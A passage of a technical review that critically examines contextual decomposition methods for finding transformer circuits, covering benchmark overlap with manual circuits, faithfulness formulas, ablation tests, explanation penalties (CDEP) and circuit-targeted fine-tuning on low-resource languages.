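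ROC AUC gives every head in the list the same weight, so the backup heads matter more to the score than to the model. If a method ranked the other 18 manual heads perfectly but placed the eight backup heads at random, its score would fall by about 15 percentage points. Placing the three name movers at random would lower it by only about 6 points, although these heads contribute most to producing the answer. Hsu and colleagues partly attribute CD-T's advantage to the supporting heads, which are thus the least justified part of the standard.

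The manual method and CD-T also share some assumptions, which makes agreement between their circuits less informative. Wang and colleagues patched in activations from sentences with random names, and CD-T measures each head's deviation from its average over the same kind of sentence. Neither method can detect a head whose output is the same in every such sentence, so a CD-T circuit could match the manual one even if both are missing such heads.

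Leaving out the MLPs is a larger gap. Wang and colleagues left them all in place. The model could usually still do the task when they ablated any one MLP after the first, but it failed when they ablated all of these together. IOI therefore depends on the MLPs, but neither circuit explains what they do. On greater-than, the circuit omits the main computation. If the last MLPs raise the probability of later years, the heads mostly supply them with information about the starting year. Finding all eight heads would show how that information reaches the end of the prompt, but not how the model compares two numbers.

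The overlap with the manual circuits is therefore good evidence that CD-T's scores are far from arbitrary, since random scores could not plausibly reach 97%. It is weaker evidence that CD-T is better than EAP, because the advantage is small and the manual circuits could be wrong about more heads than the two methods disagree on. Hsu and colleagues do not test CD-T on small transformers built by compiling a known program into the weights, which would be a cleaner test because the correct circuit is known in advance.

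### Testing by other groups

CD-T's developers measured the 97% themselves, and neither of the later comparisons mentioned earlier can confirm it. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* left CD-T out, and Nur'aini and colleagues applied a modified version of it to a different task.

Repeating the comparison should be fairly easy, because the models and the code are public and a search over whole heads takes seconds. The most useful additions would be separate scores for each task, corrected reference lists, and the full ranking of heads from each method. With the rankings, readers could see whether CD-T's advantage comes from the name movers or from heads near an arbitrary cutoff.

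## Ablation tests of the recovered circuits

A recovered circuit can overlap with the manual circuit and still do the task badly, or do it well with heads outside the manual circuit. Ablation tests how well the recovered circuit does the task without comparing it to the manual one. The researcher keeps the circuit's heads, replaces the output of every other head with its average, and measures what share of the model's performance remains. This share is the circuit's faithfulness, which the two versions of CD-T calculate differently.

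### Two formulas

In July 2024, Hsu and colleagues used only the logit of the correct class. They divided the circuit's logit by the full model's logit for each input and averaged the ratios:

$$F_{2024} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{C(x)}{M(x)}\right] \times 100\%$$

If the model gives the correct class a logit of 4 on one report and 5 on another, and the circuit gives it 2 and 1, the ratios are 50% and 20%, and the faithfulness is their average, 35%.

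The size of this ratio means little by itself because logits have no natural zero. Adding 6 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but changes the first report's ratio from 2/4 to 8/10. The ratio also ignores the other classes, so a circuit could score 50% on a report and still give a wrong class the highest logit. One report can also dominate the average. If the correct class's logit on a third report is 0.1 in the model and 1 in the circuit, that report's ratio is 1,000% and the average rises to 357%.

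This happened when Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the manual IOI circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They calculated a similar ratio for each prompt, using the difference between the two names' logits, and a few prompts gave values of tens of thousands of percent. Averaging the ratios gave substantially higher faithfulness than dividing the average numerator by the average denominator.

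The ICLR version of CD-T averages first and subtracts a baseline:

$$F_{2025} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the task's measure averaged over the dataset, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every head ablated. If the full model scores 3, the circuit 2 and the fully ablated model −1, the faithfulness is 3/4 = 0.75. Faithfulness is now 0 when every head is ablated and 1 when none is, and adding a constant to all the scores does not change it.

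Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some heads push the model away from the right answer. Suppose a model has seven heads whose effects add up. Five raise the score by 1 each, two lower it by 1 each, and the score is 0 without them. The full model scores 3, while a circuit of the five helpful heads scores 5, so the circuit's faithfulness is 5/3, or about 1.67. Hsu and colleagues explain the values above 1 in their results the same way.

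A circuit made of any three of the five helpful heads would have a faithfulness of exactly 1, although it leaves out four of the seven heads. So Hsu and colleagues' only evidence that their circuits "perfectly replicate" the model's behaviour is that the average scores match. Errors on different prompts can also cancel out. If the model scores 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 6 and 0, the faithfulness is again 1. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread of this kind in the manual IOI circuit, which matches the model fairly well on average but not on many individual prompts.

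In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) avoid the cancellation by squaring the gap between circuit and model on each prompt before averaging. The two-prompt example then scores 9, and a perfect match would score 0.

### The pathology reports

The July 2024 experiment used 2,907 reports on patients who had their prostate removed at the University of California, San Francisco, between 2001 and 2018. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to read each report and output the primary Gleason grade, which describes the most common pattern of cells in the tumour. The sample reports in the paper state the grade outright, in phrases such as "gleason score 4 + 3 = 7", so the model mostly has to find the right number. It was correct 85.8% of the time.

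They calculated the average activations from 500 reports and measured faithfulness on 200:

| Circuit | Heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| CD-T | 30 | 46.0% |
| Path patching | 18 | 41.9% |
| Random | 30 | 1.26% |
| Random | 18 | 1.08% |

They present this as evidence that CD-T finds a more faithful circuit than path patching does. But CD-T's circuit has 30 heads and path patching's has only 18, and adding heads usually helps. The sizes differ because CD-T's search ran for five levels of six heads, while path patching's ended after three. A fair comparison would cut CD-T's circuit to 18 heads or extend path patching's to 30. The difference is also only 4.1 percentage points, with no error bars, and no other group can check it because the reports are confidential.

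Each "head" here is an attention head at a single token position. The average report has 471 positions, so 30 heads are only 0.04% of the model.

Counting nodes by position also makes the random circuits very easy to beat. The classifier uses only the vector at the first token, and only attention heads move information between positions. With every other node fixed at its average, a head at position 200 can affect the answer only if the circuit also includes a head at the first token to bring its output there. If the researchers drew the random nodes from all positions, about 94% of the random 30-node circuits would contain no node at the first token, and their output would be the same as with every node ablated. The 1% would then be roughly the score of an empty circuit. Random heads at the same positions as those in the CD-T circuit would have been a much better baseline.

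The low random scores show that an empty circuit does not score well under the 2024 formula. It scores about 1%, so subtracting a baseline, as in 2025, would only lower the 46.0% to about 45%.

Hsu and colleagues don't say how many reports the circuit classifies correctly, so it is unclear what the 46% means for classification. A circuit would score 50% if it halved every logit, which would leave the model's predictions unchanged, but also if it halved only the correct logit, which would cause many more mistakes.

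Position 200 holds a different part of the text in each report, and only the first token is the same in all of them. Because the positions are fixed, a head that reads the grade at position 200 in one report may read something irrelevant in the next. This may be one reason why more than half of the correct logit is missing.

### Greater-than and docstring completion

Hsu and colleagues list the scores of specific circuits for two of the three ICLR tasks, with all the MLPs left in place. The greater-than score is the total probability of later years minus that of earlier years. The docstring score is the correct variable name's logit minus the highest logit among the function's other variables.

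| | Greater-than score | Greater-than correct | Docstring score | Docstring correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.817 | 99.2% | 3.661 | 100% |
| CD-T circuit | 0.761 | 98.1% | 3.235 | 57% |
| Manual circuit | 0.768 | 98.9% | 2.884 | 54% |
| Manual circuit plus three heads | – | – | 3.524 | 66% |
| All heads ablated | −2.095 | 0% | −2.095 | 0% |

On greater-than, the CD-T circuit and the manual circuit each contain eight heads, or 5.5% of the model's total. The CD-T circuit scores slightly lower, but both keep 93% to 94% of the full model's score, so eight heads are nearly enough for the attention part of this task. The task also depends on the MLPs, though less than one might expect. Keeping only the manual circuit's heads and ablating most of the MLPs as well still gave a score of 0.727.

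On docstring completion, the CD-T circuit performs better than the original manual circuit but worse than the enlarged manual one. The original manual circuit has 8 heads, CD-T's has 9 or 10 (the published list repeats a head), and the enlarged manual circuit has 11. Performance therefore rises with circuit size, so the table can't show which method chose its heads better.

By the ICLR formula, the CD-T docstring circuit has a faithfulness of (3.235 + 2.095) / (3.661 + 2.095) = 0.93. But the test includes only prompts that the full model gets right, and the circuit gets 43% of them wrong. The circuit may fail badly on some prompts and overshoot on others, which would cancel out in the average. Or it may often prefer a word that isn't one of the function's variables, which the score would not count. In both cases, 0.93 makes the circuit look much closer to the model than it is.

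### An impossible baseline

The greater-than score of −2.095 in the last row of the table is an error, because the score is a difference between two sums of probabilities and can't be lower than −1. The docstring score is a difference of logits and could be −2.095, so most likely someone copied the docstring value into the wrong table.

Using −2.095 as the baseline makes greater-than circuits look better than they are. The CD-T circuit's faithfulness would be 2.856 / 2.912 = 0.98, but a useless circuit, one that gives earlier and later years the same total probability, would score 0 and still have a faithfulness of 0.72. If the true baseline is between −1 and 0, which fits the 0% of correct guesses, the CD-T circuit's faithfulness is between 0.93 and 0.97.

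The mistake doesn't affect how the circuits rank, because changing the baseline only rescales their faithfulness scores. A circuit that scores the same as the full model has a faithfulness of 1 whatever the baseline is. The comparisons with EAP and with random circuits would therefore hold even if the plots used the wrong number.

### How many heads it takes to reach 1

To compare CD-T with EAP, Hsu and colleagues ranked the heads by each method's importance scores, without pruning, and added them one at a time while keeping the rest ablated. As another baseline, they added heads in random order. CD-T reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than EAP on all three tasks. In the abstract, they claim this advantage over "the baselines", but they left ACDC out of this experiment because scoring its individual nodes would have taken hours.

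Reaching 1 early is a questionable goal, though. In the seven-head example, a ranking that starts with the helpful heads reaches 1 after three heads and then overshoots, while one that starts with the two harmful heads reaches 1 only when all seven are included. The second ranking isn't worse at describing the model, and it might be better if the harmful heads have large effects. A more informative comparison would measure how far each method's circuits are from the model on individual prompts, at every circuit size.

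The manual circuits reproduced the model's average score better than CD-T or EAP circuits with the same number of heads. This counts in favor of using the manual circuits as a standard, despite the doubts raised in the previous section.

The manual circuits are larger than they need to be. Shi and colleagues removed edges from these circuits one at a time, starting with the least important. They could delete about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness. An automatic method should therefore have room to improve on them.

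### Comparison with random circuits

A circuit that keeps most of a model's performance is less impressive if many random sets of heads do the same. Hsu and colleagues check this with a test that Shi and colleagues designed, which works as follows:

1. Choose a fraction $q^*$, such as 0.8, and a size for the random circuits.
2. Draw $n$ random circuits of that size and count how many are less faithful than the candidate.
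3. Assume that the candidate's true chance of beating a random circuit is no more than $q^*$, and calculate the probability of getting at least that many wins.
4. If that probability is below 5%, conclude that the true chance is higher than $q^*$.

The test gets harder as the random circuits get larger. At $q^*$ = 0.8, the CD-T circuits passed against random circuits with up to about 60% of the model's nodes for IOI and greater-than, and up to about 80% for docstring completion.

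Hsu and colleagues describe this result as their circuits being "80% more faithful than random circuits", which is wrong. The CD-T circuit was more faithful than at least 80% of the random circuits, but the margin could be much smaller than 80%. For example, if its faithfulness were 0.93, and eight of ten random circuits scored 0.92 while the other two scored 0.95, it would be more faithful than 80% of them, by only 0.01 each.

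Even that is hard to establish from the ten draws they report. If the true chance of winning were 80%, the candidate would win all ten comparisons with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so a perfect record would not pass the test at the usual 5% level. That would take at least 14 draws. Ten wins out of ten only support the claim that the true chance is above 74%, and eight out of ten only that it is above about 49%. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for their own tests. (The ICLR version says that the researchers repeated "the process" ten times. If each repeat involved many circuits, the evidence is stronger, but they don't give a number per repeat or any p-values.)

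The candidates also had an advantage because they were the best CD-T circuits the researchers found, chosen by faithfulness from searches with and without separate token positions, while each random circuit was a single draw. A fairer test would compare the best of several searches with the best of an equal number of random circuits. I doubt this would make the random circuits competitive at small sizes, but it could matter at 60%.

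How the results change with the size of the random circuits is more informative than the pass mark. Shi and colleagues point out that if a circuit performs the task, a random circuit should match it only by containing it. The greater-than circuit has eight heads, and a random set of 60% of the model's heads includes all eight only 1.4% of the time. That figure doesn't reach 20% until the random set has about 82% of the heads. If the circuit were strictly necessary, it should keep beating 80% of random circuits up to that size. The actual limit was around 60%, so some random circuits apparently do as well without all eight heads. The limit is imprecise because there were so few draws, but it is consistent with the ablation results on IOI, where backup heads take over when the main ones are missing.

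### Whether the model needs the circuit

All of these experiments keep the circuit and ablate the rest of the model, which tests whether the circuit is sufficient. Hsu and colleagues don't report the opposite test, a knockout, which ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. If performance hardly fell in that test, the model would have another way to do the task, and the circuit would be only one of several explanations.

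Knockouts have problems too. Shi and colleagues ran them on the manual circuits, replacing activations with ones from a prompt whose key words they had changed. For both IOI and greater-than, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out only the circuit. A circuit can't be more important than the whole model, and they attribute the result to artefacts of the replacement data. The effect disappeared when they used zeros instead. They conclude that a knockout alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

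### The same averages in the search and the test

CD-T's search and the ablation test use the same averages over reference prompts, so neither can detect a head whose output is the same on all of those prompts. If the model depends on such a head, the test can't show that the search missed it.

However, the search estimates each head's effect with the decomposition rules, while the ablated model computes its output in the ordinary way, so the test isn't circular. If the rules for attention or the MLPs badly misallocated credit, the search would pick the wrong heads and the circuit would perform poorly. So the good results on greater-than are some evidence that the rules work well enough to rank heads, despite the mismatches between estimated and actual effects in small examples.

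There is also a case for using the same reference throughout, since the reference helps define the task. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a small transformer compiled from a known program that reports the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input, but replacing it with zero destroys information the program uses. An earlier evaluation counted that connection as part of the correct circuit, but the algorithms it tested replaced values with ones from other inputs, so they missed it. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of replacement that the algorithms used, all three algorithms they tested recovered it perfectly.

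The objection applies more strongly to the comparison with EAP. EAP estimates the effect of changing an activation to its value on one altered prompt, not to an average over many. If Hsu and colleagues ran EAP as published, they scored its circuits with a kind of replacement that CD-T was designed for and EAP was not. They don't say whether they adapted it. The original work on greater-than and docstring completion also used activations from individual prompts, and those manual circuits still did well, so the mismatch doesn't necessarily lower a circuit's score. Testing every circuit with both kinds of replacement would show how much of CD-T's advantage comes from using the same reference as the test.

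### Mean and zero ablation

Hsu and colleagues also tested CD-T circuits with zero ablation. The circuits' faithfulness tended to be lower than with mean ablation on greater-than and docstring completion, and about the same on IOI. Hsu and colleagues prefer mean ablation because it is less destructive and preserves a general concept of the task.

But a higher score under mean ablation doesn't make it the better test. On greater-than, the averages come from prompts that also end in the middle of a year, so the ablated heads can still signal that two digits should come next, and the circuit only has to supply which digits. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to do both. Miller and colleagues make the same distinction for IOI. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if the goal is only to learn how the model picks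 between names.

Other details of the ablation can matter as much as the choice between means and zeros. The manual IOI circuit originally had a faithfulness of 87%. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit and got higher values when they averaged over more reference prompts, and lower ones when they ignored token positions. Ablating connections instead of whole heads, while still distinguishing token positions, raised the median faithfulness well above 100%. A gap of a few percentage points between two circuits is therefore meaningful only if both were measured with the same procedure.

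## Using the scores to train and adapt models

The scores can also guide training. If they correctly show what a model relies on, training the model to lower a feature's score should make it ignore that feature. Retraining only the highest-scoring attention heads should also be an effective way to change how the model does a task. Researchers have tried both methods, using words and pixels as the features in the first.

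### Penalising a score

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, introduced contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). The user marks a group of features $S$ in a training example and states what score the group ought to have, which is usually zero. Training then minimises

$$\sum_i \sum_c -y_{i,c}\log f(x_i)_c \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \sum_S \lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S} \rVert_1$$

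The first term is the ordinary prediction error over examples $i$ and classes $c$. In the second, $e_{i,S}$ is the target score and λ scales the penalty. Suppose a review's prediction error is 0.3 and a word the model should ignore has a β of (0.4, −0.4) for the two classes. With λ = 2, the loss is 0.3 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.9, and training can reduce it by changing the network's weights so that the word's β shrinks.

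Rieger and colleagues call the targets "ground-truth" explanations, while the later overview *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* calls them "prior knowledge". The newer term is better because the user may be wrong about what the model should ignore.

Rieger and colleagues also pass the decomposition through a softmax, a step missing from the printed loss, and they don't specify what the softmax compares. If it compared the classes, its outputs would sum to 1, so their distance from a target of zero would always be 1 and the penalty would have no effect on training. More likely it compares β with γ for each class. In that case, a β of zero doesn't minimize the penalty. If γ is 2, a β of 0 still gets a share of 0.12, and the network can lower the loss further by making β negative.

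CD suits this use because it computes the scores in a forward pass, so ordinary backpropagation can adjust them, whereas penalising a gradient requires the gradient of a gradient. Rieger and colleagues describe CDEP as often orders of magnitude faster and more memory-efficient than gradient methods, but their measurements on a small digit classifier don't show this. An epoch took 17.1 seconds with CDEP, 11.2 with a penalty on squared gradients (RRR, a 2017 method by Ross and colleagues), and 17.8 with a penalty on expected gradients, which average over several reference inputs. CDEP also used the most memory. Rieger and colleagues expect the advantage to appear when the early layers of a large network stay frozen, and memory did limit RRR to small batches on their largest network.

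The penalty also depends on CD's rule for cross-terms. An LSTM could use a forbidden word to open a gate for content from the words around it. The original rule puts the product of the gate and that content in γ, so the word's score could be zero while the prediction still depended on the word. Training might therefore teach the network to move an effect from β to γ instead of removing it, so the evidence that the penalty worked has to come from the network's predictions after training, not its scores.

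### Skin lesions, digits and film reviews

The most realistic experiment used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch next to them, and none of the malignant ones did, so a network could learn to treat a patch as a sign of health. Rieger and colleagues found the patches automatically, by looking for regions whose colour differed from typical white skin, and penalised their scores. (On darker skin, this rule might mark the skin itself.)

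| Training | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

CDEP has the highest AUC in both columns, but it beats discarding the patched images by only 0.01. RRR may have done poorly partly because its memory use required small batches and a low learning rate.

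The table also gives little evidence that patches affected accuracy. The ordinary network does better when the test includes patched images, which would fit with relying on patches, but the network trained without patched images improves almost as much. The lesions in those photographs are therefore probably easier to classify. Pasting patches onto photographs of malignant lesions would have been a more direct test. In heat maps from Grad-CAM, a separate gradient-based method, the patches did have less importance for the CDEP network.

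The same photographs contained another misleading signal that nobody had penalised. By a rough count, 13% of the malignant lesions and 5% of the benign ones had a ruler or similar measure beside them. Both the ordinary network and the CDEP network learned to use this signal. CDEP can remove only the shortcuts the user knows about.

The other experiments planted a signal that matched the label in training but not in the test set:

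| Data | Planted signal | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | Each digit has its own colour | 0.2% | 31.0% |
| DecoyMNIST | A grey patch in one corner | 60.1% | 97.2% |
| SST reviews | "Text" or "video" in every sentence | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| SST reviews | "A" or "the" in 27% of sentences | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| SST reviews | "He" or "she" in 2% of sentences | 64.2% | 78.0% |

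In the last row, the accuracy is for test sentences that contain one of the pronouns.

The ColorMNIST experiment relies most on CD's treatment of interactions. A single pixel can show colour but not shape, so Rieger and colleagues penalised the scores of single pixels but not those of groups. Neither gradient penalty gave accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing. CDEP reached 31%, which shows that the network had started to use shape, though colour still caused errors on most digits. The penalty doesn't stop a network from detecting colour from several pixels together.

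On DecoyMNIST, by contrast, the gradient penalties reached 99.0% and 97.8%. When a misleading feature is separate from the rest of the image, CD's scores have no clear advantage over gradients.

The text results are closest to the original purpose of CD. Penalising the planted words raised accuracy by 10 to 19 percentage points, so the scores must have tracked at least part of those words' effect. How much of the effect remained is unclear without the accuracy of the same LSTM trained on unaltered reviews. The LSTM in the 2018 CD paper got 87% on ordinary SST reviews, which suggests that much of the effect remained, but it was a different network. The text experiments don't include a gradient penalty, so they can't show whether CD was the best choice of score.

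A final experiment raised a score instead of lowering it. It used COMPAS, a set of records of US defendants used for predicting who will reoffend. Hiding race from the network hardly changed how often it wrongly labelled people as likely to reoffend. Rieger and colleagues then trained it to give race and its interactions more importance. Among defendants who had not reoffended, the share wrongly labelled fell from 47% to 39% for black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white ones, while overall accuracy rose slightly. The result is interesting for fairness research, but it is weak evidence about CD, because a higher score for race could just as easily have made the predictions more biased.

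### Two changes for ordinary text

Nur'aini and colleagues use CD-T to decide which parts of a language model to retrain. Their main task is sentiment classification with NusaX, a dataset that contains the same sentences in Indonesian and ten local languages, labelled positive, neutral or negative. They use the Indonesian sentences to find a circuit, then retrain its attention heads on small amounts of Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau.

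Their first change to CD-T replaces the average over matched prompts with a label-balanced mean, an average over ordinary sentences with equal numbers from each class.

A small reference set may be unreliable. In an earlier version of the paper, Nur'aini and colleagues repeated the first round of the search on the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B with four random seeds and 50 reference sentences. They drew the reference and search sentences either from the examples they had used to fine-tune the model or from a separate subset. The top-ranked head was the same under both conditions for only one seed, and the top-ranked head's score was always lower with the separate subset, by a factor of 3 to 21. They fine-tuned a separate model for each seed, so some of the variation between seeds may reflect real differences between the models.

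The second change is to give the relevance score a sign. At the output, the score is β's logit for the correct label minus its average logit for the other labels. If β contributes 1.2 to "positive", −0.3 to "neutral" and 0.5 to "negative", and the sentence is positive, the score is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. At a target inside the network, there are no logits, so Nur'aini and colleagues use the direction that the output layer would read as evidence for the correct label:

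$$v = w_c - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq c} w_k, \qquad R = \frac{\beta \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert_2}$$

Here $w_k$ is the output layer's weight vector for label $k$, $c$ is the correct label, and $n$ is the number of labels. The score is the length of β in the direction $v$, with a minus sign if β points the opposite way.

For an example with two labels and two-dimensional activations, let the output weights be (0.2, 0.1) for "positive" and (−0.1, −0.3) for "negative". On a positive sentence, $v$ is (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5. The activation at the target is (4, 6), and the search scores three heads:

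| Head | β | γ | Unsigned score | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−4, −4) | (8, 10) | 8/18 = 0.44 | −2.8/0.5 = −5.6 |
| B | (2, −1.5) | (2, 7.5) | 3.5/9.5 = 0.37 | 0/0.5 = 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | (3, 5) | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 |

The unsigned score from Hsu and colleagues compares only the sizes of β and γ. It ranks head A first, although A pushes the activation towards the wrong label, and B second, although B's contribution doesn't favour one label over another. The signed score reverses this order and puts C first.

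The signed score assumes that useful information inside the network already points in the direction that the output layer reads. This is reasonable for heads near the output, but early heads, such as the duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit, often write information for later heads to process. The signal from a duplicate-token head need not point towards the correct name, so the head could score zero even if the task depends on it.

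The earlier version compared the two scores directly. As the search moved back through Qwen's layers, the faithfulness of circuits found with the signed score rose steadily. Circuits found with the unsigned score did worse at greater depths, and their faithfulness did not always rise. Most heads selected with the unsigned score were in the first three layers, while more of those selected with the signed score were in the middle of the network. These results support the change, but faithfulness was measured as accuracy, and leaving out heads that oppose the correct label is an easy way to raise accuracy.

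### Keeping and removing the selected heads

The latest version uses Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 512 attention heads, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 672. After pruning, the circuits average 62.8 heads in the 1B model and 52.5 in the 3B model. Nur'aini and colleagues compare the circuits with equally large sets of other heads: those with negative scores, those with scores near zero, and random heads from outside the circuit.

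Using mean ablation, they measure how much of the full model's accuracy the selected heads keep by themselves (faithfulness) and how much the model loses without them (knockout). The results for Indonesian, averaged over four seeds, are:

| Heads | 1B faithfulness | 1B knockout | 3B faithfulness | 3B knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 80.99% | 52.82% | 73.44% | 53.91% |
| Negative scores | 39.08% | 3.87% | 34.77% | 31.25% |
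| Scores near zero | 41.20% | 1.76% | 37.50% | 9.77% |
| Random, outside the circuit | 42.96% | 14.08% | 37.89% | 4.30% |

These percentages are easier to interpret as accuracies. The published decimals are consistent with the full 1B model being right on 71% of sentences, in which case the circuit alone would be right on 57.5%. Guessing evenly among three labels would be right on 33%, which counts as 47% faithfulness. The control sets score below that, at 39% to 43% faithfulness, so they show no measurable ability to do the task. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that these sets keep some accuracy because the model stores its abilities redundantly, but the results don't require that explanation.

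The circuit keeps about 64% of the 1B model's advantage over guessing, which is lower than the 81% figure. The same calculation gives about 45% for the 3B model, assuming a full-model accuracy of 64%, which is consistent with that model's figures.

The knockout results are more impressive. Without the circuit, the 1B model's accuracy falls from 71% to 33.5%, about the level of guessing, while removing the same number of random heads outside the circuit leaves it at 61%. The 3B model's accuracy is 29.5% without the circuit and about 61% without the random heads. In both models, the signed score identifies heads that the model needs for Indonesian sentiment. Hsu and colleagues did not report knockouts for their own circuits, so these results provide evidence for CD-T that was missing.

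Removing the heads with negative scores lowers accuracy by 31% in the 3B model and by 3.87% in the 1B model. If these heads worked against the correct label, as their scores imply, removing them should have raised accuracy. Either the projection gives some heads the wrong sign, or they have another function that the model needs.

Faithfulness figures are less informative for the local languages because the full model does worse on them. In the 1B model, the Indonesian circuit has a faithfulness of 102.55% on Buginese, but random heads get 87.76%. The full model's accuracy on Buginese works out at only 49%, so even a set of heads that has lost most of the ability can keep a high percentage of that accuracy.

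### Retraining only the circuit

Nur'aini and colleagues call their training method circuit-targeted supervised fine-tuning (CT-SFT). It updates only the circuit's heads and the layer-normalisation weights, so the MLPs and the other heads stay frozen. They train on 25, 50, 75 or 100 sentences in one local language, then test the model on that language, and on Indonesian to see how much of its original ability it has kept. They compare CT-SFT with control methods that retrain the same number of heads from outside the circuit, and with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices.

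| What is retrained | 1B, local languages | 1B, Indonesian | 3B, local languages | 3B, Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.8% | 73.5% | 30.1% | 56.0% |
| Circuit | 54.4% | 69.5% | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| Heads with negative scores | 53.2% | 69.7% | 59.7% | 76.7% |
| Heads with scores near zero | 50.5% | 65.5% | 58.0% | 76.3% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 53.6% | 70.3% | 58.7% | 77.1% |
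| LoRA | 50.3% | 73.0% | 55.1% | 73.1% |

In the 1B model, retraining the circuit gives the best average accuracy on the local languages, but retraining random heads comes within one point of it. In the 3B model the two tie, and retraining heads with negative scores does better than both. Retraining the circuit in the 1B model raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points on Javanese and Minangkabau but lowered it by 2 on Acehnese. Most of the change comes from the heads, since retraining only the layer-normalisation weights gives an average accuracy of 50.7%.

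Good transfer shows that the retrained heads can do the new task, but it doesn't show that they did the original one. All the heads write to the same residual stream, so training can make use of heads that contributed little before. Nur'aini and colleagues call this capacity recruitment, as opposed to editing the model's existing mechanism. The circuit's large knockout effect is therefore compatible with the random heads' equally good transfer, because knockout tests what heads do before training, while transfer tests what they can do after it. For the same reason, poor transfer would not show that the circuit was wrong.

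Recruitment is a plausible explanation that further ablation could test. After retraining random heads on Javanese, one could ablate them and see whether the model loses its new ability in Javanese but keeps its ability in Indonesian. If the new ability depended just as much on the original circuit, the random heads would more likely be adjusting that circuit's inputs or outputs than replacing it.

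The abstract states that CT-SFT "uniquely minimizes" the loss of earlier abilities, but the table does not support this for Indonesian. Tuning random heads preserved slightly more Indonesian ability at both model sizes, and LoRA preserved the most in the 1B model. Nur'aini and colleagues therefore also test the models on Indonesian emotion and topic classification. On topics, the 1B model scored 69.3% after CT-SFT, 64.3% with random heads and 48.5% with LoRA, but in the 3B model random heads beat CT-SFT by 70.3% to 68.5%. On emotions, CT-SFT beat random heads in both models, by 4.1 points in the 1B and 3.3 in the 3B.

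The topic test probably does not measure retention in the 3B model. Before retraining, that model scored only 20.0% on topics, and training on sentiment in another language raised its score by nearly 50 points. The model seems unlikely to have learned about topics from sentiment data. The test requires it to generate one of a few exact labels, and the sentiment training probably taught it to answer in that form. This would also explain why its Indonesian sentiment accuracy rose from 56.0% to 77.0%.

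The reverse may have happened when Nur'aini and colleagues retrained all the parameters of the 3B model. Accuracy on the local languages reached 60.1%, the highest of any method, but topic accuracy fell to 5.0% and emotion accuracy to 1.0%. Guessing would score 14% on the seven topics and 20% on the five emotions. The model may have begun to answer every question with a sentiment label, which is a failure but doesn't necessarily mean that it had lost the underlying knowledge. The researchers also used the same training settings for every method and acknowledge that full retraining and LoRA might do better with their own settings.

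### Inference between sentences

In XNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Qwen2.5-0.5B and the 1B Llama model initially performed near chance, so Nur'aini and colleagues trained them on 250 English examples before searching for circuits in English and adapting the models to Thai, Vietnamese, Spanish and Chinese.

In English, Qwen's circuit has a faithfulness of 52.5%, compared with 44% to 45% for the control sets. The trained model gets 74.4% of the English test right, so the circuit alone would be correct about 39% of the time, only a little above guessing. On Thai, all three control sets have higher faithfulness than the circuit. Knocking out the circuit in English still has the largest effect, at 43.7%, but knocking out random heads has an effect of 33.4%. The search evidently found heads that Qwen uses for this task, but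 they are far from sufficient, and they stand out much less from the other heads than the Llama circuits did on sentiment.

The Llama results are harder to interpret because the model got only 47.0% right in English after training. Guessing would score 71% on faithfulness, compared with 78.0% for the circuit. In English, knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out the controls, but in Thai it does less damage than knocking out random heads.

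Retraining Qwen's circuit raised average accuracy in the four languages from 62.6% to 63.5%. Accuracy rose only in Thai, from 50.8% to 57.6%, and fell slightly in the other three. Retraining the heads that had negative scores gave a higher average, 64.4%, and kept more of the model's English ability (73.7% against 72.0%).
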